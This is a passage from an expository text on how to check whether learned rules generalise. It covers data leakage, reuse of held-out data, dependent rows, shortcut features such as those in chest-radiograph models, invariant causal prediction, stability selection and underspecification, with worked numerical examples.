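Both percentages are shares of all the puzzles, so the figure for fresh worlds includes a few formulas that had failed on the given ones. Of the GPT-5.4 formulas that were valid on the given worlds, only 28.5% stayed valid on the fresh ones. Yet on the given worlds GPT-5.4 had come closer than any other model to the theoretical minimum number of exceptions, exceeding it by about 0.4 per world, compared with about 1.05 for Opus 4.6. It did this with long formulas that dealt with the given worlds case by case. On puzzles where several models had found valid formulas, 85% of the formulas that were at most as long as the puzzle generator's own stayed valid on the fresh worlds, compared with 28%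 of the longer ones.

Validity dropped more on fresh worlds when the puzzle left out information. When the puzzle included every fact, the validity of Opus 4.6's formulas fell from 100% on the given worlds to 87% on fresh ones. When some facts were missing and the formula had to work whatever they were, validity fell from 99% to 49%.

Batzoglou added worlds to each puzzle specifically to defeat simple wrong formulas, but did not do this for the fresh worlds. The fresh worlds were therefore not quite a random split, and Hoeffding's bound doesn't strictly apply. The difference should have made the fresh worlds easier, though, so it probably doesn't explain why so many formulas failed on them.

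Survival is also weak evidence that a formula is informative. A formula that labels every object exceptional is valid in every world, old or new, but does not identify the unusual ones. Batzoglou therefore counts exceptions too. Even among formulas that survived, the number of unnecessary exceptions typically rose by about one per world.

### Leakage

The bound assumes that the held-out cases had no influence on the rule, but information often crosses the split. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define *leakage* as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that comes from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship is missing from the cases the scientific claim is about, so the held-out score is usually too good. The paper describes eight types of leakage.

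| Type of leakage | How it happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | The analyst scores the model on the data that trained it |
| Shared preparation | The analyst fills in missing values, or copies rare cases to balance the data, before splitting |
| Shared choice of variables | The analyst uses all the data to decide which variables to keep |
| Duplicates | The same record lands in both sets |
| Illegitimate variables | A predictor stands in for the outcome |
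| Wrong order in time | The training set contains data from after the test period |
| Dependent cases | Both sets contain different records of the same person |
| Unrepresentative test set | The analyst leaves out the hard cases, such as borderline autism |

Choosing variables before splitting the data can hide a spurious correlation, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, half of whom died, and 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each of them, all irrelevant. The fact that best matches the deaths will match them in about 66 patients by luck. If the researcher picks this fact before splitting the patients into two halves, it will be right about 66% of the time in the held-out half too, because the researcher used those patients to choose it. On new patients it will be right half the time. If the researcher splits the patients first and picks the best match among 50 of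 them, it may reach 73% in that half but will average 50% in the other, which reveals that the match was luck.

A rule that uses an illegitimate variable may still be true. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that used blood pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. People who take the drugs usually do have high blood pressure, and this would hold in new data. But doctors prescribe the drugs after the diagnosis, so the rule can't help them diagnose someone new. Deciding which variables are legitimate takes knowledge of the subject, and no way of splitting the data can provide that.

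The 2023 article counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had 648 papers in 30 fields when last updated in May 2024. In law, a single review found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The total comes from reviews by people who went looking for errors in their own fields, so we can't turn it into a rate for science as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

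They also reran studies that predict civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used stand-ins for the outcome as predictors. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the study, states that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

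### Using the same held-out data again

Each time an analyst changes a rule in response to its held-out score, the rule adapts a little to the held-out cases. The score can then overstate how well the rule works on new cases, even if every score was computed correctly.

Suppose 1,000 held-out outcomes are coin tosses, so that no rule can do better than 50% on new ones. An analyst submits a list of 1,000 random guesses and learns only its score. If the score is below 50%, the analyst flips every guess. After collecting 101 such lists, the analyst predicts each case by majority vote. The average list is only about 1.3 percentage points better than chance, but the vote gets about 60% of the held-out cases right. With 1,001 lists, it gets about 79%.

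The analyst's vote was one of 2¹⁰¹ possible votes, because each list could have gone in flipped or unflipped. With k that large, the margin is 19 points, so the 60% doesn't establish real skill. Correcting for only 101 rules would give a margin of 6.4 points and make the 60% seem to show skill. The bound still holds if k counts every rule the analyst could have ended up with. In ordinary research, nobody can count those rules, because people change their models after seeing scores and don't record how.

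*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to test more rules on the same held-out data before overfitting to it. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly. Instead, a program compares each rule's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. This gives the analyst enough information to notice overfitting but reveals little about individual held-out cases. The protection runs out if the program reports too many large differences.

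In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether the problem is serious in practice by studying more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. During a contest, competitors can repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on one part of the held-out data. The final ranking uses a second part, whose scores they don't see until the end. If competitors had overfitted to the first part, their scores should have been lower on the second. Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of this in most contests.

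That is good evidence that some reused test sets are still useful. The random-guess trick exploits the scores, whereas most competitors are trying to predict the outcome. But the result doesn't transfer easily to a researcher working alone. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that impartial organisers prepare the data for a contest and keep the answers to themselves, while most scientists who use machine learning can see the whole dataset while they build their models.

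### Rows that are not independent

A table with 1,000 rows may contain far fewer than 1,000 independent cases. Suppose 100 patients each had ten scans, and an analyst randomly holds out a fifth of the scans. For any held-out scan, the chance that the patient's other nine scans were also held out is about one in two million, so almost every held-out scan has at least one scan from the same patient in the training set. A model could learn to recognise the patients and recall their diagnoses, and so score well without learning anything about the disease.

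Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that used images of tissue to predict gene mutations. Its claim was about new patients, but its training and test sets contained images of the same patients. Proteins cause a similar problem because they come in families, so a model that predicts what a protein does may have been trained on close relatives of every protein in the test set.

The usual remedy is to split the data by patient or protein family instead of by row. Time series need a gap between the training and test periods, because today's value often resembles yesterday's. If the process changes over time, Camacho recommends making the gap as long as the model will run without an update.

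Splitting by patient removes the bias but doesn't increase the number of patients. If the held-out set has 1,000 scans from 100 patients, the safe choice for n in Hoeffding's bound is 100, which gives a margin of 13.6 points instead of 4.3. The true uncertainty may be smaller if scans from the same patient vary a lot.

Splitting each person's data between the training and test sets is sometimes correct. If a watch learns its owner's normal heartbeat and only has to detect that person's unusual ones, the test should use data from the same person. The harder problem is that analysts may not know how their rows depend on one another. Two patients might share a doctor, a laboratory or a faulty machine that nobody recorded.

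### A shortcut in both halves

A careful analyst could in principle avoid all the mistakes described so far, but even if the split is perfect and used only once, and the cases are independent, both halves share any peculiarities of the source. As Camacho puts it, held-out data are independent only of what the analyst does after splitting, not of the steps that produced the data.

One experiment shows this with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to sort passages into two categories. In training, every passage in one category was in Spanish and contained computer code, and every passage in the other was English prose. The intended rule was "code or prose", but "Spanish or English" worked equally well on these passages. When the researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and English passages with code, it sorted them by language.

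A random split of the training passages could not have revealed this. The two rules give the same answer for every passage in both halves, so they would get the same score however many passages were held out. More data would narrow Hoeffding's margin around that score without helping to choose between the rules. The asthma rule and the earlier blood-test rule would also pass a test on a random split, because the patterns behind them hold in both halves.

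Held-out passages can't show what is true of the model either. An analyst could test the claim that the model detects code against the model's answers on held-out passages from the original source. If the model sorted them all by language, the claim would still match every answer and have perfect measured fidelity, even though it names the wrong feature.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features of text, such as formality, hedging and lying, in 663 pairs. They trained the model on each pair twice, with the features matched up in opposite ways. They used the results to rate each feature's strength, like a chess rating, and the higher-rated feature won in 92.4% of the pairs they had left out of the rating calculation. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier for lies might therefore learn a more conspicuous feature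 that happens to accompany the lies in its training data.

Telling the model in words which feature to use usually moved it in the right direction. The detailed results need some caution, because AI systems did much of the work and the researcher who wrote it up thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong. The same researcher gives the overall story around an 80% chance of being correct.

Real data rarely fit a pattern as perfectly as the Spanish and English passages do. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 held-out passages break the pattern. The language rule scores 98%, a result few people would question, but it gets all 20 exceptions wrong. An analyst who suspects that language is the shortcut can check by scoring those 20 separately. Without that suspicion, the analyst would have to collect passages from a source where Spanish isn't paired with code.

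## Held-out environments and constancy across them

### Leaving out a whole environment

A shortcut that holds in every record from one source may fail in data from a new source. An analyst who already has data from several environments, such as hospitals, can treat one of them as the new source. In *leave-one-environment-out validation*, the analyst sets aside every record from one hospital, finds a rule using the other hospitals' records and scores it on the records set aside, then repeats this for each hospital. This is cross-validation with whole hospitals in place of random groups of records.

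In an invented example, four hospitals each contribute chest X-rays from the same number of patients, half of whom have pneumonia. At hospitals A, B and C, staff use a portable machine for 90% of the patients with pneumonia, who are often too ill to leave their beds, and for 10% of the others. Hospital D uses a portable machine for everyone. One rule predicts pneumonia if the image came from a portable machine. Another predicts it if the lungs show a cloudy patch, and this second rule is correct for 78% of patients at every hospital.

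| Rule | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Cloudy patch | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 78% |

A random split mixes the hospitals, so both halves give scores close to those in the last column, and the analyst picks the portable-machine rule. Scoring each hospital separately shows that this rule does no better than chance at D. Averaging the four scores still leads the analyst to the wrong rule, so the worst score matters more here than the mean.

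If a program finds a new rule each time an environment is left out, the scores can belong to different rules. When D is left out, the portable-machine rule does best on the remaining patients, so the program chooses it, and it scores 50% at D. When A is left out, the portable-machine rule is right for only 77% of the remaining patients, so the program chooses the cloudy-patch rule instead, which scores 78% at A.

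A new environment can also expose a wrong claim about a model. Suppose a model uses the portable-machine rule but somebody believes it detects cloudy patches. If the machine and the patches are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis, the claim matches the model's output for about 72% of patients at A, B and C. At D, where the model labels everyone as having pneumonia, it matches for only 50%.

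Data from a changed environment is not enough to expose spurious rules if the analyst pools it with the rest. *Beyond Discriminant Patterns* (Du, Ramamoorthy and colleagues, 2021) simulated this with if-then rules. Nine-tenths of the training data came from one environment and one-tenth from a second, in which an unrecorded variable depended differently on the outcome. Five of the learned rules each picked out 73% to 85% of the positive cases in training, but only 11% to 20% in the second environment. That environment made up too little of the training data to affect which rules looked best.

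Four hospitals are also a small sample of hospitals, however many patients they have. If a rule failed at one hospital in five, a random sample of four would include none of those hospitals 41% of the time. Bringing that below 5% would take a sample of 14.

### Chest radiographs

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports a real shortcut of this kind. According to Oh and Jin, deep networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest radiographs predicted well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

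The positive and negative images came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also helped predict the diagnosis. The researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Some of the highlighted regions had nothing to do with the infection, such as the markers that label the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.

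The drop in performance alone would not prove that the networks used a shortcut, because the new hospitals might have had milder cases or poorer images, which would make a sound rule less accurate too. The researchers therefore swapped the side markers between positive and negative images, and this changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The swap is much better evidence than the drop that the networks relied on the markers. Recognising that a side marker is not a sign of disease still took some knowledge of radiography, because the maps highlighted markers and lungs in the same way.

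Data like these can also make it impossible to hold out a source for testing. If one source supplies only positive images and another only negative ones, holding out either leaves the network with just one diagnosis to learn from, so each source needs both positive and negative patients.

### Invariant causal prediction

A rule can predict fairly well at a new hospital even though the best weights there are different. A stricter test is to check whether the relation itself stays the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a way of finding causes, which puts Woodward's idea of invariance into statistical form. *Invariant causal prediction* works like this:

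1. List every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the relation between those predictors and the outcome is the same in every environment. Reject the set if the differences are too large to put down to chance.
3. Return only the predictors that belong to every set that passed.

In one version of step 2, the analyst fits a single equation to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

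The earlier example of lung inflammation shows why step 3 is necessary. The severity of an infection, X₁, causes inflammation, Y, which raises a blood test reading, X₂. Suppose two hospitals use the same testing machine, with t = 1, but severity has a variance of 1 at the first and 4 at the second. The table gives the best rule for each set of predictors, with its mean squared error in brackets.

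| Predictors | First hospital | Second hospital | Constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2.00) | 0 (5.00) | No |
| Severity | X₁ (1.00) | X₁ (1.00) | Yes |
| Blood test | 0.67X₂ (0.67) | 0.83X₂ (0.83) | No |
| Both | ½X₁ + ½X₂ (0.50) | ½X₁ + ½X₂ (0.50) | Yes |

Two sets of predictors pass, and severity is the only predictor in both, so the method returns severity. The rule with both predictors is more accurate and just as constant across these two hospitals, but it would fail at a third hospital with a different machine.

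If the researchers test each set at significance level α, the method guarantees that

P(every predictor it returns is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds because the true set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it passes, no predictor outside that set can belong to every passing set. The guarantee depends only on this one test, so an analyst who runs thousands of tests does not need to correct for their number.

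As with any causal rule, the environments must not change the mechanism that produces the outcome, but the analyst doesn't have to know which predictors they changed. The main version of the method also assumes that the relation is linear and that no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its predictors. Finally, how analysts divide the data into environments must not depend on the outcome. They could divide patients by year of admission, for example, but not by how well the patients recovered.

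Peters and colleagues compared the method with six others in 100 simulated settings, with 1,000 datasets in each. It wrongly named a cause in no more than about 5% of datasets, consistent with its guarantee, while every other method had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best method for finding exactly the right set of causes in only 23 of the settings, while another method, LiNGAM, was best in 54.

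The researchers also tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples of normal yeast as one environment and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene as the other. In one example, the activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the deletion strains than in normal yeast, so the empty set of predictors failed. Once the researchers took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, the two environments no longer differed significantly.

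Peters and colleagues could check some predictions directly. When the method named one gene as a cause of another, they measured the second gene's activity in a strain that lacked the first gene and had been kept out of the data used to make the prediction. They counted the prediction as correct if that activity was in the highest or lowest 1% of its normal range. Random guesses would be correct by this standard about 9.2% of the time. The most significant effect the method found was that of gene 5954 on gene 4710.

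This check is more lenient than the guarantee, because it also accepts indirect causes. The researchers thought some of their assumptions probably failed in yeast, where hidden variables may affect many genes at once. As a precaution, they made predictions for a gene only if at least one set of predictors fitted the data reasonably well.

### Constancy for if-then rules

Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, adapted the idea to rules of the form "predict yes if this condition and that condition both hold". They started from an older program, the Set Covering Machine, which adds conditions one at a time. Each new condition rules out the cases that fail it, and the program chooses the one that rules out many negative cases and few positive ones. Godon and colleagues added two checks:

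- Before adding a condition, look at the cases that it would rule out. If the proportion of positives among them differs between environments, discard the condition.
- After adding a condition, look at the cases that are left. If the proportion of positives among them no longer differs between environments, stop.

In the simulation, the outcome is positive when two causes are both present, except that random noise reverses 5% of the results. A third variable, which is an effect of the outcome, copies the outcome 95% of the time and otherwise records which environment the case came from. This effect predicts the outcome better than the causes do, with an error rate of about 2.3% instead of 5%.

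The first check detects the problem because each environment has 10,000 cases. Requiring the effect to be present would rule out about 9,100 cases in one environment, about 48 of them positive, and about 7,700 in the other, none positive. Chance would almost never produce that difference. With only 100 cases per environment, the expected numbers of positives would be about 0.5 and 0, so the check would usually miss the difference.

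In 100 runs, the ordinary program never relied on the causes alone. The adapted one did so in at least 96 runs with up to seven irrelevant variables, and in 86 to 96 runs with between 10 and 200. A nonlinear version of invariant causal prediction did equally well with up to five irrelevant variables, but succeeded in nine runs with six and in none with seven. Godon and colleagues attribute this decline to the method's statistical tests, which lose power as the number of variables grows.

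If a difference between environments is missed, invariant causal prediction accepts an extra set of variables, which can only shorten its list of causes. In the if-then version, the same error can let a spurious condition into the rule.

Godon and colleagues also used six real datasets, each with a list of variables known to be causes. The adapted program used more of these variables than the ordinary program did in four datasets, and about the same number in a fifth. Its rules were less accurate in five of the six. For example, when predicting whether diabetes patients would return to hospital, its rules were wrong 46% of the time, while the ordinary program's were wrong 38% of the time.

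Those error rates come from random splits of the data, so they don't show which rules would do better at a hospital that was not in the data.

### Invariant risk minimization

To test sets of predictors, an analyst needs a list of meaningful predictors. This is a problem with photographs, because a single pixel means very little. In *invariant risk minimization*, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, a network learns its own features from the raw data. Training favours features for which the same final predictor is the best one in every environment. Written as a formula, the aim is to

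minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w is the best predictor from Φ in every environment e

Here Φ stands for the features, w for the predictor that uses them, and Rₑ for the error in environment e. In practice, programs replace the strict condition with a penalty for breaking it.

The two-hospital example shows a weakness in the aim itself. A rule that uses severity alone satisfies the condition, but so does a rule that adds half the severity to half the blood test, and this combined rule has a lower error. The method would therefore choose the combined rule, which depends on the testing machine. Invariant causal prediction avoids this mistake because it keeps only the variables that all the constant rules share.

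Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski made a more general objection in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021). In the linear problems they studied, the method can prefer spurious features unless there are more training environments than spurious features. In nonlinear problems, it can fail badly if the test data differ enough from the training data, which is when people would want to use it. Having more environments than spurious features is not sufficient either. In the example, there are two hospitals and only one spurious blood test, but the test works the same way in both.

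Later methods answer part of this objection. EILLS (Fan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty for inconstancy to ordinary regression and explicitly chooses which predictors to keep. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) compares such methods and reports that EILLS can recover the true causes if the environments differ enough. Otherwise, both EILLS and invariant risk minimization may include variables that are not causes, so the objection about the choice of environments still applies.

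### Finding more causes

Invariant causal prediction has about a billion sets of predictors to test when there are 30 predictors, and it often returns few causes or none.

For each predictor, Zhang and colleagues search for the most nearly constant rule that leaves it out, instead of testing every set of predictors. If even that rule varies too much between environments, the predictor must be a cause. Their program can discard large groups of sets without examining each one and can prove how close its answer is to the best possible. In their experiments, it found more causes than invariant causal prediction while still limiting false ones. They attribute this partly to comparing the weights in each environment directly, because tests based only on the errors can miss a change in the weights. Their main method assumes a linear relation, and its error guarantee is only approximate in finite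 samples.

Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, keep the original tests but ask for a weaker guarantee. The usual method must avoid even one false cause, which is difficult when real causes correlate strongly with other variables. Li and Goeman instead make statements about groups of predictors. In one simulated dataset, eight of ten predictors were causes, but the original method found only predictor 4. Their method also found, with 80% confidence, that at least three of predictors 1, 4, 6 and 9 were causes. This was correct, since all but 6 were, but the method could not identify which three.

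They also offer a limit on the average proportion of false causes. In the same dataset, one set that met a 20% limit contained seven predictors, two of which (29%) were not causes. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average over many datasets. Such a guarantee may be good enough for choosing which experiments to run next, but not for deciding how to treat a patient.

*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects of all predictors in all environments jointly, instead of testing sets of predictors. It accepts a predictor if its effects are clearly different from zero and nearly equal across environments. This makes it practical to use more predictors. But the blood test in the two-hospital example has a weight of one half at both hospitals, so it would pass along with severity. Constant weights are safer evidence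 if the way the suspected shortcut works also changes between environments.

### When constancy misleads

Environments may differ too little, or in the wrong way, for the method to find causes. If the two hospitals have equally ill patients and differ only in their testing machines, inflammation has the same distribution at both. The empty set of predictors then passes the test, so the method returns nothing, although severity is a cause. Bühlmann points out that the guarantee holds even when the environments don't differ at all, and that it doesn't ensure the method will find any causes. So an empty result is not evidence that the predictors have no effect.

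More data from the same two hospitals would not help. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normally distributed noise, the method can identify every cause if each predictor has a suitable, separate intervention. Sometimes a single intervention on the right cause is enough. Changing an effect of the outcome, such as the blood test, can only rule out that effect as a cause.

An environment can also make a true rule fail. Suppose that the hospitals differ in severity as before, but only the second one uses the drug from the earlier example, which lowers everyone's inflammation by 2. Patients with the same severity then have different average inflammation at the two hospitals, so the test rejects severity, even though it is still a cause. The test also rejects the other three sets, so the original method returns no causes. Li and Goeman's version instead returns every predictor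 when no set passes, because no passing set leaves any of them out. On these data, it would wrongly name the blood test as a cause. Anyone using such a program should check whether any set passed before reading the list of causes.

Analysts can partly remedy this problem if only a few environments are likely to have it. For example, if they believe that at most one of ten hospitals has changed its treatment, they can accept any set of predictors whose relation to the outcome is constant across at least nine of the ten. This protects true rules but makes spurious ones harder to reject.

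Hidden confounders can also cause true rules to fail. Suppose that frailty, H, which nobody recorded, worsens both the infection and the inflammation:

- X₁ = H + noise with variance v
- Y = X₁ + H + noise with variance 1

If H has a variance of 1, ordinary regression gives severity a weight of 1 + 1/(1 + v). This weight is 1.5 at a hospital where v is 1 and 1.25 at one where v is 3, even though an extra unit of severity adds one unit of inflammation at both. The test would reject severity because its apparent effect changes.

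Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test for such cases. It accepts severity if there is some number γ for which Y − γX₁ has the same distribution in every environment. Here γ = 1 works, because subtracting X₁ leaves only frailty and noise, which have the same distribution at both hospitals. The guarantee still holds if the environment is unrelated to the hidden variable. But ordinary regression can't find γ, and a brute-force search takes exponentially longer as the number of predictors grows.

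Researchers often compare methods on benchmarks, shared datasets with some environments for training and others for testing. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks are unsuitable for this purpose because shortcuts learned in training still help in the test environment. The earlier blood-test rule, for example, beats the severity rule until t reaches 1.75. If a benchmark tested both at t = 1.4, the spurious blood-test rule would have an error of 0.84 and the causal severity rule an error of 1.00. A reader might conclude that looking for causes makes predictions worse in new environments.

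On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the training environments are also the most accurate in the test environment. Salaudeen and colleagues identify this as a warning sign that the test may not penalize shortcuts. If it did, models that relied more on a shortcut should have done better in training and worse in the test. An analyst who suspects a particular shortcut can also measure how well it predicts on its own in the held-out environment. If it still predicts well there, a good score for the full model doesn't show that the model avoids the shortcut.

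In the worst case, the shortcut works in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients for a chest radiograph may be an example. Some differences in positioning follow from the direction of the X-ray beam, but the rest had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of the datasets that DeGrave and colleagues used. If one model detected disease and another detected positioning, and both features matched the diagnosis equally well for every available patient, the two models would make identical predictions and get the same scores, and data from another hospital would distinguish them only if positioning no longer matched the diagnosis there.

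A single ill patient positioned like a healthy person could settle the question, but no such patient appears in this scenario. A researcher would have to create the case by editing signs of disease into an image without changing the patient's position, or look for it in a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both approaches require the researcher to already suspect that positioning matters, and the models' scores would give no reason to suspect it.

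## Perturbation stability

An analyst who can't get data from another hospital can still check whether a rule survives changes to the available data or the training. The analyst can repeat the learning on a different sample of the same records, or with a different training seed, and see whether the same rule comes back. This shows how firmly the data and the method determine the rule. To find out what one particular model responds to, the analyst can alter the inputs to the trained model in ways that shouldn't matter under the rule, such as rewording a sentence, and see whether the output stays the same.

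### Stability selection

Suppose that researchers have measured 1,000 things about each of 200 patients and want to know which of them predict recovery. A common tool is the *lasso*, which fits a linear equation but adds a penalty for large weights:

minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ βₖxᵢₖ)² + λ Σₖ |βₖ|

Here yᵢ is the outcome for patient i, xᵢₖ is that patient's value for predictor k, and βₖ is the predictor's weight. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects predictors. A larger λ leaves fewer predictors. With so many predictors and so few patients, the selection can change a lot if a few patients join or leave the sample.

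Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, use this instability as a filter. Their method works with the lasso or any similar procedure:

1. Draw half of the records at random.
2. Run the procedure on that half and note which predictors it keeps.
3. Repeat this with new random halves, about 100 times in all.
4. For each predictor, work out the share of halves in which the procedure kept it.
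5. Select the predictors whose share is at least π, a cutoff such as 0.9.

If V is the number of irrelevant predictors that get through, then under two assumptions its expected value has a limit:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of predictors and q is the average number that the procedure keeps from each half. With q = 20, π = 0.9 and p = 1,000, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. Researchers who ran many such analyses would expect at most one false selection for every two of them.

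The formula is easier to understand if we pair each half with the patients it leaves out. The procedure has at most a q/p = 2% chance of selecting an irrelevant predictor in any one half. The two halves of a pair contain different patients, so the chance of selecting it in both is at most 0.02² = 0.0004. If the procedure selects a predictor in 90% of the halves, it misses the predictor in the other 10%. Those misses affect at most 20% of the pairs, so it selects the predictor in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. For an irrelevant predictor, this share of pairs averages at most 0.0004, so the chance that it reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.05%. Across 1,000 predictors, the expected number of irrelevant ones selected in at least 90% of the halves is therefore at most 0.5.

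The 2% figure assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing, which is usually safe, and that the irrelevant predictors are exchangeable, meaning that none is more likely than another to look relevant. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish and that real data may not satisfy it. An irrelevant blood test that closely follows a real cause could have a much higher chance of selection than 2%.

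*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) draws the halves in pairs from the start and shows that the original limit then holds even with a single pair. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), Shah and Samworth also provide limits that need neither assumption. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) explains that they treat the probability of selecting each predictor as the main quantity of interest. Unlike the original limit, their limits concern predictors that the procedure would rarely select, so an irrelevant predictor that it selects in most samples doesn't count as an error.

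Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with activity levels for 4,088 genes. They left six genes alone and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 between samples, so that any link between those genes and vitamin production was due to chance. The ordinary lasso, with its penalty λ chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled. When they also varied the penalty on each gene at random from run to run, all six unshuffled genes were chosen before any shuffled one.

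That is good evidence that the method filters out chance correlations. It doesn't show how the method handles confounding, because shuffling a gene's values also breaks any link that a common cause produced.

### Stable lists of rules

If-then rules can be very sensitive to the sample. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, cite the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that removing just 2% or 3% of the training data can considerably change a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a branching series of questions. Their program, SIRUS, looks for rules that recur across many trees:

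1. Find the nine values that divide each numerical variable into ten equal groups of cases. Trees may split the variable only at these values.
2. Grow thousands of trees, each from a random sample of the records and with a random choice of variables available at each split.
3. Turn every path through every tree into a rule, and count the share of trees that contain it.
4. Keep the rules whose share is above a threshold, drop any that are redundant given more frequent ones, and average the predictions of the rest.

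For 887 passengers on the Titanic, the program produced seven rules. One predicts a 19% chance of survival for men and 74% for women. Another predicts 20% for passengers who paid less than £10.50 and 50% for the others.

To measure stability, Bénard and colleagues compare two lists of rules with the formula

stability = 2 × (number of shared rules) / (total length of the two lists)

Two lists of seven rules that share five would score 10/14, or 0.71. The table gives results for a dataset of 270 heart patients. The error is 1 minus the AUC, so lower is better.

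| Method | Stability | Error | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.83 | 0.10 | 16 |
| Bayesian rule lists | 0.75 | 0.22 | 4 |
| Node harvest | 0.48 | 0.12 | 35 |
| RIPPER | 0.41 | 0.21 | 3 |
| RuleFit | 0.35 | 0.12 | 22 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 10 |

SIRUS had the best average rank for stability across 19 datasets, but Bayesian rule lists were more stable on the Titanic data, scoring 0.88 to SIRUS's 0.76. RuleFit had the best average rank for accuracy. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS to numerical outcomes. This version was about as accurate as other leading rule learners and produced shorter, more stable lists of rules.

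These scores probably overstate every method's stability. Bénard and colleagues define stability as agreement between lists from two independent samples, but they had only one sample of each kind, so they compared lists from different rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. Any two rounds share eight of the nine groups of records they learn from.

### Decisions before the learning starts

Resampling leaves out many of the decisions that can affect a rule. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, argue that analysts should vary every decision that another competent person might have made differently, including how they phrase the question, clean the data and choose a model. They ask analysts to specify the result that should be stable, the changes it should survive, and a measure of how much it moves.

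Before checking stability, the analyst discards models that predict poorly, because they could make a sound result look unstable. Suppose three kinds of model pass this screen and there are two sensible ways to fill in missing values. With 100 resamples of the data for each combination, the analyst gets 600 estimates of, say, the effect of age, and could report the range that contains the middle 80% of them.

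Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, give an example of how data cleaning can affect model performance. The data described children with head injuries at 25 emergency departments, and the aim was to identify those who could safely avoid a CT scan. Students on a graduate statistics course each cleaned the data with guidance from a clinician, and they handled missing and inconsistent entries in widely different ways. The performance of the resulting models varied about as much across the students' cleaned datasets as it did across bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) of each dataset. Resampling only one cleaned dataset would have missed the uncertainty due to cleaning.

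### Equally accurate models that disagree

Sometimes a rule changes between runs because the data don't determine which rule is right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

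When several rules fit the training data equally well, the training seed can determine which one a model learns. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁, x₂ and y are equal in every training record. Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions on these records. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one in proportion to the prediction error times the value of its feature. Because the two features are equal, both weights change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

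If the seed gives starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1, training ends at 0.7 and 0.3. If it gives −0.2 and 0.4, training ends at 0.2 and 0.8. The two models agree on every record from this source. But for a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first predicts 0.7 and the second 0.2.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a shortcut that improves predictions on data from the same source as the training data. Surgeons often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. The marks can reflect things the surgeon knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use them. We would then expect every well-trained model to have the same fault, whereas models trained in the same way can have different faults if the training process is underspecified.

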